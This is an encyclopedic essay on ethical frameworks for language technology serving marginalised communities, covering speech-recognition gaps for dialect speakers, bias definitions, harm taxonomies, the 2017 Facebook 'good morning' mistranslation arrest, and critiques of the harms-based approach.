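# Ethical frameworks for language technology that serves marginalised communities: the harms-based approach and its critics

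## Language technology and the people it serves badly

Language technology is software that recognises, translates, classifies or generates speech, writing or signing. It includes phone dictation, machine translation, the filters that social media companies use to find abusive posts, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. The research field that builds it is natural language processing (NLP). Millions of people use these tools every day in schools, homes, hospitals and offices, as Markl notes in *Defining language and managing its use* (2025). Some people encounter them without choosing to, such as job applicants whose interviews are scored by software.

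Language technology often works worse for people who already have less power over institutions, and get less from them, because of language, race, disability, gender, sexuality or colonial history. Researchers call these groups marginalised communities. The most common ethical response, the harms-based approach, is to identify the harms a system may cause and who bears them, then try to measure and reduce those harms. Critics argue that a list of harms seldom explains why a system's behaviour is wrong. They base their explanations on injustice, what people are actually able to do, fair distribution, or a community's authority over its own language.

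Much of the trouble starts with the examples developers use to build the software. To make a speech recogniser, they collect recordings with transcripts and adjust the program until its output matches the transcripts. OpenAI trained its recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of labelled speech. Developers build moderation filters from posts that people have marked as offensive or harmless, and chatbots from huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Such software works best on language that resembles its examples, so the choice of examples determines, knowingly or not, who the product will work for.

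### Different groups, different failures

Speakers of a stigmatised variety of a large language usually get a tool that works, but less well. ("Variety" is linguists' neutral word for any language, dialect or accent.) Speech recognisers still make more errors on African American English and many minority accents than on mainstream US English. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that the accent gap had not reliably narrowed across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Of these, 53.5% reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion when using voice tools, and 49.8% listed giving up on the technology among their ways of coping. One Atlanta respondent said, "I feel inadequate speaking my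 own first language." The researchers recruited through community centres, campuses and word of mouth, so the percentages describe these respondents and not their communities at large.

Speakers of many other languages have no tool at all. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of people who speak Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole and may not find their language among those supported. Error rates do not capture this failure because there is no transcript to check. The number of speakers does not explain it either. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but hardly any presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, trace this contrast to colonial history. Languages that people mostly speak and seldom write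 also leave developers with little text to collect.

When a small language has text online, a machine may have produced it. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he first deleted almost all of it. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source of text in such a language, so developers who train translation systems on it also train them on the mistakes of earlier systems.

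Deaf people who sign face a different obstacle. Markl observes that developers usually take "language data" to mean text or speech, which leaves out signing before anyone has measured anything. She compares such designs to a door that only lets in people who can climb the steps and push it open. A strong designer may never notice that its weight keeps others out. A voice assistant with no camera and no model of any sign language excludes signers in the same way.

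Some disabled people who speak have dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles blur the speech. *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) cites studies from 2010 and 2019 in which speech recognisers did poorly with dysarthric speakers. Those systems are now old, but voice control is an assistive technology, and it may still fail to recognise the speech of the people who find a keyboard hardest to use.

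Software can also misdescribe people's gender or sexuality, including people who don't use it. Coreference resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points to work on systems that assume everyone is either a man or a woman. Given "Alex said they would be late", such a system may search for a group of people because it wasn't designed to recognise "they" as a single person. A related worry is that text classifiers will react to the word "gay" regardless of what the sentence means.

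Many people belong to more than one of these groups, and the disadvantages interact. Markl and McNulty discuss a test of commercial speech recognisers in which error rates were higher for men than for women, and the difference was much larger among Black speakers than among white ones.

### Standard varieties and the judgement of speakers

A standard variety is the form of a language that prescriptive grammars codify and schools teach. It is normally close to the speech of wealthy, high-status people, from whom it gets its prestige. Linguists find no variety inherently better than another. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, argue that no community speaks "standard" American English, and that it is an abstraction people can define only by contrast with the speech of marginalised groups.

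Language ideologies are beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct, educated or respectable, and so about the people who speak in those ways. Linguistic anthropologists have described how judgments about speech become judgments about speakers. Listeners associate a feature of pronunciation or grammar with a social group, then treat it as if it reflected the group's character. A dropped consonant sounds careless, for example, so its speaker seems careless too. Listeners overlook whatever doesn't fit this impression, such as the regular grammar behind the feature, and judging someone's English to be bad becomes almost the same as judging the person to be uneducated.

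In one experiment, listeners judged creaky voice, the low rattle also known as vocal fry, more harshly in young women than in men, which suggests that they were judging the speaker more than the sound. Such judgements have practical consequences. Markl and McNulty cite studies which found that second-language speakers of English are less likely to be hired and often seem less credible to listeners.

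There is a respectable case for standard varieties, since a shared form helps strangers understand one another, makes administration easier and can open the way to education. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that the benefits have never been evenly spread. One could add that the argument supports having a common form available but gives no reason to regard other forms as broken.

Much of the research on language technology and race concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. It emerged among enslaved Africans and their descendants from British dialects of English, African languages and, in some cases, creoles. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes two of its features. Speakers may leave out *is*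 or *are* in the present tense, as in *She happy*, but only where mainstream English allows a contraction (*she's happy*). Mainstream English does not allow *I know where she is* to be shortened to *I know where she's*, and AAE speakers keep the verb there too. Speakers may also simplify a consonant cluster at the end of a word, so that *test* becomes *tes'*. They do this more often before a consonant than before a vowel, and speakers of mainstream English do it too. A third feature, habitual *be*, marks what usually happens, so *I be in my office at 7.30* means that the speaker is usually there at that time, not that she is there now.

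The "deficit" view holds that African American English (AAE) is bad English and that its speakers are linguistically inadequate. It ignores AAE's rules, and it persists despite decades of work by linguists. Blodgett and colleagues collect evidence of the harm it does. Schools penalise children for speaking AAE, landlords turn away callers who "sound Black", and people in court misunderstand or disbelieve testimony given in AAE. People who hold the deficit view usually propose that the speakers change.

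The same view can enter software without anyone stating it. AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and filters meant to keep only "quality" text remove it more often than mainstream English. Blodgett and colleagues repeat an Apple employee's account of a boss who came close to stating the view. When the employee, who was working on Siri's speech recognition, asked about AAE, the boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." Ignorance of AAE's grammar is a weaker excuse than it was. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) compared models with expert annotators on five grammatical features of AAE in real conversation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, scored 0.91 out of 1.

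### What "bias" means

Researchers tend to call all of this "bias", a word that causes much confusion. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a literature review by Ghosh and Wilson, traces the word to the game of bowls, where it means the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve, and from there to statistics. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, stay close to that neutral meaning. They define bias as systematic deviation from a norm or standard, so whether something counts as biased depends on the standard used. In writing on language technology, the word has three main uses.

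A *statistical skew* exists when data or estimates differ from the population or quantity they are meant to represent, as when a set of recordings has a far smaller share of Black speakers than the country does. Specialists do not always regard a skew as a fault. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,520 articles in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* and found that some treat bias as a setting to tune. A *performance gap* exists when a system makes more errors for one group than for another. *Unfair treatment* is the moral sense of "bias". In computer science, this sense goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 applied the word to systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others.

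Skewed data often produces a performance gap that is also unfair, but the three don't always occur together. A speech recogniser trained on a perfectly representative sample of the population would have few examples of any small group's speech, so developers may have to skew the data on purpose, by over-representing that group, to close the gap. A gap can also exist without giving the worse-served group much of a grievance. For example, an older study of broadcast news found that recognisers did better with women than with men, apparently because more of the women in the recordings were newscasters and interviewers with a formal delivery.

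The most troubling case is a system that performs equally well for every group and still treats people unfairly. Markl and McNulty discuss HireVue, a company whose software ranked job applicants partly on their voices and choice of words. An audit reported that its training data was balanced by race, gender, region and job title. But the data came from interviews with successful applicants, so it reflected employers' ideas of how a professional sounds. If the software rewards long sentences and marks down creaky voice for everyone, applicants who have learned how to talk in interviews will still come out ahead, and they are more likely to be privileged. Markl and McNulty base this argument on how such tools are made. They had no hiring outcomes to test it on, and nobody had studied the product for accent bias. The argument seems right, and it means that passing one standard of fairness doesn't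 show that a system would pass another.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) notes that a model that accurately reflects an unequal world is unbiased when measured against the world as it is, but biased when measured against the world as it should be. Researchers could avoid most of the confusion by saying which comparison they intend, but few do. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, note that 82% of the 189 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review give no working definition of bias.

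### Three questions for an ethical framework

Calling a system biased settles little. An ethical framework has to specify what is bad about the system's behaviour, who decides, and what designers should do.

One of Liang and Wassink's respondents on the Gulf Coast said of talking to Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it." This apparently works, in which case no error will appear in the logs. The respondent did not sound distressed, remarking that most places are not made for everyone and "I don't take stuff that deep." People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong. Someone who looks for harms can point to the extra effort, which speakers of the standard variety never have to make, though it is neither an allocational harm, such as a lost job, nor clearly a representational one, such as an insult. Someone who starts from injustice will say that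 the arrangement wrongs the speaker even if the effort does no harm. A sceptic will say that adjusting to a machine is part of using one.

A chatbot that answers a message in African American English (AAE) with standard English treats standard English as the proper variety. If it imitates AAE instead, it may produce a caricature, and native speakers of several stigmatised varieties have rated ChatGPT's imitations as demeaning. Smith and colleagues find no single correct behaviour, and they cite research in which AAE speakers preferred chatbots that used mainstream English. That preference might reflect bad imitations, stigma, or a considered view that a machine shouldn't talk like a member of the community. Designers can't know which without asking. At present, a handful of companies choose how chatbots respond. Rules that require "real names" online also raise the issue of who decides. Murray-Rust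 and colleagues quote critics who ask who gets to say that a name is real, and whether anyone needs the rule.

If the fault lies in the errors, designers should collect more recordings and retrain the system. Of those who answered Liang and Wassink's question about contributing voice samples, 75.5% said they would. But a more accurate recogniser would not change HireVue's idea of a professional voice. Blodgett and colleagues object that such fixes assume the system should exist and leave the decisions to technologists. If they are right, a company could choose the best possible default for its chatbot and still do something objectionable by choosing it alone.

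## The harms-based approach and the case for it

In 2016, a search for words beginning with "ethic" in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, returned three results. One was a panel discussion, another was a book review, and the third dealt mostly with legal issues and data quality. Hovy and Spruit (2016), who report the search in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, attribute the scarcity to the kind of text NLP researchers had long studied. They had worked on newspaper articles and novels, whose authors the results could hardly affect. University ethics boards mostly protect the human subjects of experiments, so the boards had little reason to review this work. Researchers then turned to social media, where the authors are people writing now, whom the software can affect directly.

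Hovy and Spruit sorted the dangers by where in a project they arise. *Exclusion* comes from the data, when a model fitted to one group's language does worse on another's. *Overgeneralisation* comes from the modelling, when a system that must always give an answer guesses someone's gender or religion and gets it wrong. *Exposure* comes from the choice of research topics. If researchers keep reporting that a group's language is hard to process, the group may start to seem abnormal, while languages that nobody studies remain without tools. *Dual use* means that a censor can also use a method for decoding slang. Developers can address exclusion by thinning out the over-represented group in the training data, and overgeneralisation by letting a system decline to answer when its confidence is low. Hovy and Spruit's guiding question for overgeneralisation was "would a false answer be worse than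 no answer?" They thought an individual researcher could hardly fix dual use.

A year later, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction that most later work has used. A system causes *allocational harm* when it unfairly withholds resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, from a social group. It causes *representational harm* when it demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise that the group exists. Crawford brought the distinction to a large audience of computer scientists in *The Trouble with Bias*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Gizmodo Australia (2017) reported that her example of allocational harm was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. An example of representational harm was Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

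One harm can lead to the other. Crawford cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a "Black-sounding" name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant may see the advertisement and hire someone else. Crawford insisted that the association with crime would be harmful even if no employer ever saw it.

Representational harm, the second category, mattered particularly to NLP. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a 2023 paper on image tagging, gives the usual reason: language systems don't typically allocate jobs or loans, but they do shape what people believe about social groups. That reason has weakened because HireVue's software has ranked job applicants. In *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Talat and Blodgett (2025) also count it as an allocational harm when moderation filters penalise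 posts in African American English (AAE), because the people who write them may be unable to participate fully online.

Neither category quite fits a dictation program that makes more mistakes with some voices, so researchers added a third, usually called *quality-of-service harm*. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives a practical reason for measuring such gaps. Researchers rarely benchmark what happens to people after a language model produces text, but differences in performance are easier to test. The paper's standard is performance that is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups", which leaves open what would justify a difference.

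### The method applied to an arrest

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling, with a coffee and a cigarette, beside a bulldozer at a building site in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit. He captioned it "good morning" in colloquial Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. Because attackers had used bulldozers before, the photograph seemed to confirm the translation. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that the police realised their mistake only while questioning him. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* reports that they released him after several hours. Haaretz added that no Arabic-speaking officer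 had read the post. Police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the rest of Haaretz's account, according to the AFP story in The Express Tribune, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

The linguist Emily Bender uses the arrest, citing The Guardian's report of it, to teach people how to anticipate harm. Her method in Bender (2024), *Societal Impacts of Language Technology*, starts by listing the people a technology affects. It borrows from value sensitive design, in which designers identify these people, find out what they value, and design to support those values. *Direct stakeholders* use the system or knowingly work on it, for example by labelling data. *Indirect stakeholders* are affected by the system without using it, or supply training data without knowing it.

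Here the officers were the direct users. The man they arrested was an indirect stakeholder, since he had written in his own language and needed no translation. So were other Palestinians who post in Arabic, and the people whose writing had trained the translator. A company that consulted only its users would have missed the person with the most to lose. A commenter on the Language Log post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) noticed that the mistranslation came with a link inviting the reader to "rate this translation", but people who need a translation are badly placed to see that it is wrong.

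The next task is to foresee what could happen to the people on the list. Bender (2024), in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, gives the questions that reviewers for NAACL, a major NLP conference, asked about papers in 2021. They asked what harm might follow when a system works correctly, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it, and whether any of these harms would fall mainly on people who are already marginalised.

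Asking these questions about Facebook's translator reveals harms beyond the error. A correct translation would have prevented this man's arrest, but accurate translation of Arabic also helps the Israeli military monitor Palestinians' social media. Bender observes that better coverage of language varieties makes more surveillance possible. A wrong translation can turn a greeting into a threat. Arresting someone based on the output of a tool for reading friends' posts is arguably misuse. These harms fall most heavily on Palestinians, whose posts the authorities search for signs of an attack.

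Harms are harder to foresee than hindsight suggests. Blodgett, Liao and colleagues (2022) called foreseeing and mitigating them "an elusive goal" in *Responsible Language Technologies*, a panel at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. They noted that language tasks are open-ended and that developers build them into many different products. The eight panellists wanted NLP to borrow methods from researchers who study how people use technology. Facebook's engineers could have predicted that their software would mistranslate colloquial Arabic, but it is harder to imagine them predicting that a man would be arrested over a mistranslated caption on a photo of himself beside a bulldozer.

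The next step is to choose what to measure. Facebook was making about 4.5 billion translations a day, so an error rate of one in a million would still mean 4,500 errors daily, and an average quality score would hide the few that could get someone arrested. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) illustrates a measure better suited to finding such errors. Bilingual annotators checked translations of 2,200 Arabic tweets for errors that read as correct English but dangerously changed the meaning, especially where the writer was describing a mental health problem. Some dialect expressions were consistently mistranslated, including in tweets that meant "I want to die now". Such fluent errors mislead human readers and would also mislead any software that scanned the translations for signs of suicide risk.

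In software engineering, *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) cites the arrest as a reason to test translation software automatically, without a correct translation to compare against. The tester changes one word in a sentence and checks whether the translation keeps roughly the same grammatical structure. If the structure changes a lot, the translation is probably wrong. The method found real errors in English-to-Chinese translation, but it would probably have missed the error that led to the arrest, because a one-word caption has hardly any structure to compare.

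The remedy depends on the cause of the error, which nobody outside Facebook knows for certain. Magid reports that one letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". Readers of Language Log suggested that the software had confused the word with a similar one, or had picked a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning". One thought the greeting might be too colloquial to have appeared in the training text. If so, more examples of spoken Palestinian Arabic would help. Facebook could also withhold translations with low confidence scores, in line with Hovy and Spruit's question. One reader of the blog described a similar case, in which Facebook had long translated a Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" and later refused to translate it.

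Facebook apologised and told Gizmodo that it had "taken steps to address this particular issue". The police could have provided the most reliable safeguard, which was outside Facebook's control, by requiring an Arabic speaker to read a post before they arrested its author.

The last step is documentation, for which Bender recommends *data statements*. These record the language varieties in a dataset, the people who produced the language and the people who labelled it. A buyer can then ask what a system is likely to miss. A careful police force might have learned from a data statement that Facebook's translator had been trained on little colloquial Arabic. But officers who read a translation on Facebook aren't buying a system and are unlikely to look for its documentation. Bender says data statements are no panacea. They can help with unrepresentative data, and possibly with people's tendency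 to trust a machine too much, but probably not with problems such as giving every voice assistant a female persona.

### Three ways to sort harms

People who try to foresee harms tend to think of the ones they already know, so researchers have compiled taxonomies (organised lists of harms) to prompt them to think of others. The three below sort harms by different principles, and each draws attention to something the others make easy to miss.

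Bender's typology, which comes from her work with Alexandra D'Arcy, sorts harms by how the affected person relates to the system. It divides direct users into those who chose the technology and those who had no choice, such as a caller who must get past an automated agent to reach the emergency services. Poor speech recognition that would only annoy someone who chose the system could endanger that caller. The typology also includes annotators, some of whom do traumatic work for low pay.

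Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at DeepMind, set out 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They group these into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human–computer interaction; and harms from automation, unequal access and environmental damage. They explain how the risks in each area arise, because the origin of a risk may suggest a remedy. For example, if a model leaks private data because the data was in its training text, developers can remove it from the text.

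Less intuitively, they attribute discrimination largely to models that accurately reproduce human language, including its prejudices, so a developer can make a model better at reproducing language without reducing this harm. They leave out annotators' working conditions and risks that depend on a specific application.

For *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), mostly at Google, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks about algorithms of all kinds and grouped the harms into five themes: representational, allocational, quality-of-service, interpersonal (such as stalking or loss of privacy) and societal (such as disinformation). Quality-of-service harms include "increased labor", the extra effort some people must make to get a product to work. The Gulf Coast respondent who puts on a "white voice" for Siri is making this kind of effort, which had no obvious place in the original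 pair of categories. Because Shelby and colleagues relied mostly on academic work in English, they warn that their list reflects Eurocentric views and that many harms may be missing from the literature.

| Taxonomy | Sorts harms by | Makes visible | Where the arrest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender | The person's relation to the system | People who never use it, or cannot refuse it | Harm to an individual indirect stakeholder |
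| Weidinger and colleagues | The mechanism that produces the risk | Causes, and so possible remedies | No single place: poor performance in some languages, or surveillance |
| Shelby and colleagues | The kind of harm | Effects from one user's frustration to a whole society | Wrongful arrest, under harms to society |

By 2025 taxonomies of harms had become practical tools. Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) adapted categories close to Shelby's for *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, a guide for people who build AI systems. They spent 16 months on it, drawing on more than 100 publications and a brainstorming session with 18 specialists. The guide divides a project into six stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring the finished product, and gives a checklist of things to document at each stage. Case studies have tags such as "#AllocativeHarm", so a team can look up the kind of harm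 it is concerned about. Bender was teaching the stakeholder method to linguistics students in *Linguistics 575* (2025). Talat and Blodgett's introduction to the field adds *experiential harms*, which are effects on people's thoughts and feelings.

Taxonomies also organise records of past incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, files the arrest as *Incident 72* and, as of 2026, shows its classification under four schemes. The results are odd. A machine classifier using a taxonomy developed at MIT put the incident under "lack of capability or robustness", although the taxonomy has a category for discrimination. Another scheme has a field for whether the public sector was using the system, and the entry is "No". It also lists the system's autonomy as "High", which the scheme defines as no human taking part in carrying out the system's action.

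Those entries make sense for Facebook's product, which translated posts for the general public without supervision, but they are wrong for the police's use of it. Officers read the output and decided to make an arrest, which counts as low autonomy under the same scheme. People can only use a taxonomy to classify an incident after deciding which system, and whose use of it, to classify. Bender starts by asking who the stakeholders are, and that question would have drawn attention to the police.

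### The case for starting from harms

People who disagree about moral theory can agree that the police should not arrest a man because software mistranslated his "good morning". A utilitarian will object to his distress and a defender of rights to his loss of liberty, but they don't have to settle their disagreement before an engineer starts work on the translator. This is a considerable advantage for a field whose members come from many countries and mostly have no training in philosophy. Smith, Deng and colleagues deliberately build on it by assuming value pluralism, the view that people with different values may reach different and equally valid moral conclusions, and by offering readers tools for reasoning instead of verdicts.

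*Why ethics, why now?* quotes D'Arcy and Bender's similarly broad definition of ethics, which asks for research and technology that is "more beneficial than harmful to all those affected". This definition leans towards utilitarianism, since it appears to let large benefits to some people outweigh harm to others. People agree most easily about harms that are severe and obvious. Agreement is much harder to reach when a chatbot answers African American English (AAE) in standard English, because people dispute whether this harms anyone at all.

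The approach also gives engineers tasks they can complete. They can collect more colloquial Arabic for a translator and count its dangerous errors before and after, whereas they could never finish the task of making it just. The approach is practical for institutions too. In 2021, NAACL's ethics committee, which had two chairs and 39 other members, reviewed every paper that ordinary reviewers had flagged and could make acceptance conditional on changes. It could not have done this if each decision had needed a settled theory of justice. The questions about intended use, error and misuse are specific enough for a busy reviewer to apply to an unfamiliar system. Reviewers can also ask them before anyone has built a product, which matters because people often discover bias only once a system is already producing unfair results, as Crawford noted in the abstract of the NeurIPS talk.

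The best work in this tradition considers harms to groups and to society, despite a common suspicion that talk of harm reduces social problems to injuries suffered by one user at a time. Bender gives the example of software that identifies the language of a post. If it fails to recognise a community's dialect, a disease-warning system that relies on social media may fail for that whole community, including people who have never posted anything. Weidinger and colleagues describe a program that writes fantasy stories in which the villain is always male. No single story is objectionable, and the pattern appears only across many. (Whether researchers can define stereotyping precisely enough to measure it is a separate difficulty.) Shelby and colleagues go further and include damage to democratic institutions and the environment.

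Looking for harm can also turn up evidence that changes people's minds. Talat and Blodgett cite a 2023 study of voice assistants that made more errors for Black users than for white users. Black participants became more self-conscious than white participants, and their self-esteem and mood were lower. The study's researchers noted that these effects resembled those of everyday racial slights. A company that sees such errors as a nuisance, or doubts philosophical arguments about respect, may still take this result seriously.

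### What a list of harms leaves undecided

If Facebook's engineers had done all of this in 2016, their list would have included wrongful arrest caused by bad translation and closer surveillance made possible by good translation. More training data in Palestinian Arabic would reduce the first harm but increase the second, and the list gives no basis for deciding which matters more. Weidinger and colleagues describe a similar conflict in which efforts to stop a model producing toxic language make it work worse for some social groups.

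Shelby and colleagues say it would be a mistake to use their taxonomy to quantify the overall harm a system could do, and they offer no normative guidance on evaluating or controlling the harms they list. Weidinger and colleagues don't attempt a full ethical evaluation, which would have to weigh benefits as well as risks. A defender of the approach can reply that developers could rank harms the way engineers in other fields routinely rank hazards, by multiplying the likelihood of each by its severity. But somebody must first decide how bad an hour in custody is compared with a year of being watched, and that decision needs moral reasons the list doesn't contain. Surveys of the field have tried to establish how often researchers give such reasons. Some critics add that people can be wronged without ending up worse off, in which case even a complete list of harms would leave something out.

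The gap is widest when developers are deciding whether to build a system at all. Smith, Deng and colleagues tell developers to ask whether they need AI for a task, and whether it could hurt people even if it succeeds, but they don't say which answers should stop a project. In 2020 the organisers of a research competition invited entrants to predict people's intellectual ability and personality from their writing. After protests they changed the title and added a panel discussion, but they didn't withdraw the task.

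In 2019 a group of researchers published a system that predicted the length of a prison term from the charges against a defendant, using Chinese court records. They intended it as an independent check when courts review judgments. Bender recounts the argument that followed. Leins, Lau and Baldwin replied in 2020 that algorithms arguably should not be used at all for decisions about human freedom. A year later Tsarapatsanis and Aletras defended academic freedom as a value to weigh against such concerns. They argued that the field should default to the most permissive position on any issue because researchers around the world hold different values, and they warned of a "threat of moralism".

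Both sides could have accepted the same list of possible harms, but they disagreed about whether some decisions should never be left to software, however well it performs, and about who has the right to stop a colleague's research. NLP's main conferences have since partly addressed these disagreements. Their ethics reviewers must now tie each objection to the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, rather than only name a possible harm.

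## Do researchers say why a system's behaviour is wrong?

NLP researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for at least three kinds of finding. Some found that a model placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans. Others found that software for rating the emotion in a sentence gave different scores depending on whose name appeared in it. Still others found that filters for abusive posts rated tweets with features of African American English (AAE) as more offensive than tweets without them. The filters affect people who write in AAE, while the other two findings concern text that mentions Black people, so someone who objects to all three may need a different reason for each.

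Blodgett and colleagues gave these examples in a 2020 critique cited more than 1,400 times in under five years. They argued that calling a system biased is a moral judgement, and that researchers who make it often leave out its normative grounding, the moral reasons why the behaviour counts as wrong. They did not want to abandon the idea of harm. Two of them, Barocas and Wallach, had helped distinguish allocational from representational harm in 2017.

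A measurement can't show why a system's behaviour is wrong. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* describes a hypothetical model that gives older adults priority for flu jabs, which few would object to because flu is more dangerous for them. Many would object if a recruiter's model favoured one age group, even if the measured difference were the same.

### Motives and methods in 146 papers

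To find out how often researchers give reasons, Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology for papers published before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness". They kept papers about social bias and excluded those that used the words in a purely technical sense or used NLP to study prejudice in society instead of in software. They then followed citations forwards and backwards to find papers that used other words. They also checked the main conferences on machine learning, human–computer interaction and the web, and found nothing they had missed. The final 146 papers all dealt with written text, so the results don't cover dictation or voice assistants. The largest group, 54 papers, dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers.

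Blodgett and colleagues recorded each paper's motive for studying bias and, separately, what its technique measured or reduced. They sorted motives and techniques into the same categories, such as allocational harm and stereotyping, and one paper could fall into several. In 23 papers (16%), the motive was vague or missing. Two researchers wrote that "no human should be discriminated on the basis of demographic attributes" by an NLP system, but didn't explain what it would mean for a system to discriminate. Blodgett and colleagues classed no technique as vague, so researchers could describe what they were measuring even when they didn't say why.

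The survey found no apparent moral concern in 32% of the papers, often because the researchers were worried about performance. In one translation study, for example, the researchers observed that an excess of some gendered forms in the training data led to errors. An engineer would reasonably want to fix such errors whoever they affected, but "bias" then means little more than inaccuracy.

Even authors with a clear motive often did not explain who would be harmed, or how. One group warned that using embeddings in hiring risked "perpetuating problematic biases in important societal contexts" but did not say what the problem was.

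The mismatch between motives and techniques was greatest for allocational harm. Thirty papers (21%) cited such harms as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many researchers showed that embeddings contain a stereotype, suggested that an employer might one day use the embeddings to filter résumés, and then worked on the embeddings without testing a résumé filter.

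*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) gives evidence that this shortcut is unsafe. It tested common measures of bias on ten large language models, the kind behind chatbots, in two allocation tasks. Measures based on average differences between groups did not reliably reveal disparities in the outcomes. This could happen when, for instance, an employer interviews only the five highest-scoring applicants out of a hundred, because each group's average score is then a poor guide to who gets an interview.

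Researchers who studied stereotypes did better than most. They borrowed methods from social psychology, including the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words. They also tested for well-documented stereotypes such as the "Angry Black Woman".

### Three recommendations and a worked example

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers treat representational harms as bad in themselves, whether or not anyone later loses a job. They also recommend drawing on work outside NLP about language and social hierarchy, which may lead researchers to question things they would otherwise take for granted. For instance, NLP researchers often call unconventional online writing "noisy" and "normalise" it before using it. "Good" language may then mean whatever language existing software handles easily.

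They also want researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, even if the answers seem obvious. Finally, they recommend studying how people in affected communities actually use language, and questioning the power that technologists hold over them. Researchers might ask whether a community resists a system, or how it harms people when it works badly. Studying a community takes much longer than stating reasons in a paragraph, and few research teams can do much about who holds power.

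Blodgett and colleagues use six papers on African-American English (AAE) to show what a good explanation of why a system's behaviour is wrong looks like. In four of them, the researchers showed that basic tools, such as software that labels parts of speech, worked less well on AAE, but didn't explain why this was wrong. In the other two, which studied filters that rate AAE as more offensive than other English, the researchers added that readers might come to think worse of AAE, platforms might remove more of its speakers' posts, and speakers might have to change how they write.

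Bender's stakeholder method would uncover harms of this kind, but Blodgett and colleagues object that none of the six papers considers who speaks AAE or how other people regard them. The view that AAE is bad English has long helped to justify racial hierarchies, and a filter that scores ordinary AAE as offensive repeats that stigma. In Blodgett and colleagues' view, the filter is wrong because it continues "longstanding injustices of stigmatization and disenfranchisement", and the lost accuracy is a lesser problem.

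Suppose a filter made as many mistakes with posts about boxing, because they mention hitting people, as it does with posts in African American English (AAE). Boxing fans would have a fair complaint, but unlike AAE speakers, they have not been turned away by landlords because of how they talk. That history is a reason to fix the filter's treatment of AAE first, though an error count would treat the two cases alike. It also affects which remedies are acceptable. A pop-up advising AAE speakers to rephrase might reduce the number of deleted posts, but it would repeat the idea that they are the ones who need to change.

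The argument is weaker on how a filter spreads a stigma. If a platform never shows anyone the score, other users can't learn from it to see AAE as offensive. Speakers may draw their own conclusions when their posts keep disappearing, but researchers would have to ask them what they concluded. Blodgett and colleagues also set a very high standard by saying that techniques for reducing bias will be incomplete unless those techniques "interrogate and dismantle" the social structures behind it. No test of a filter could do that, so even useful technical papers would all fall short.

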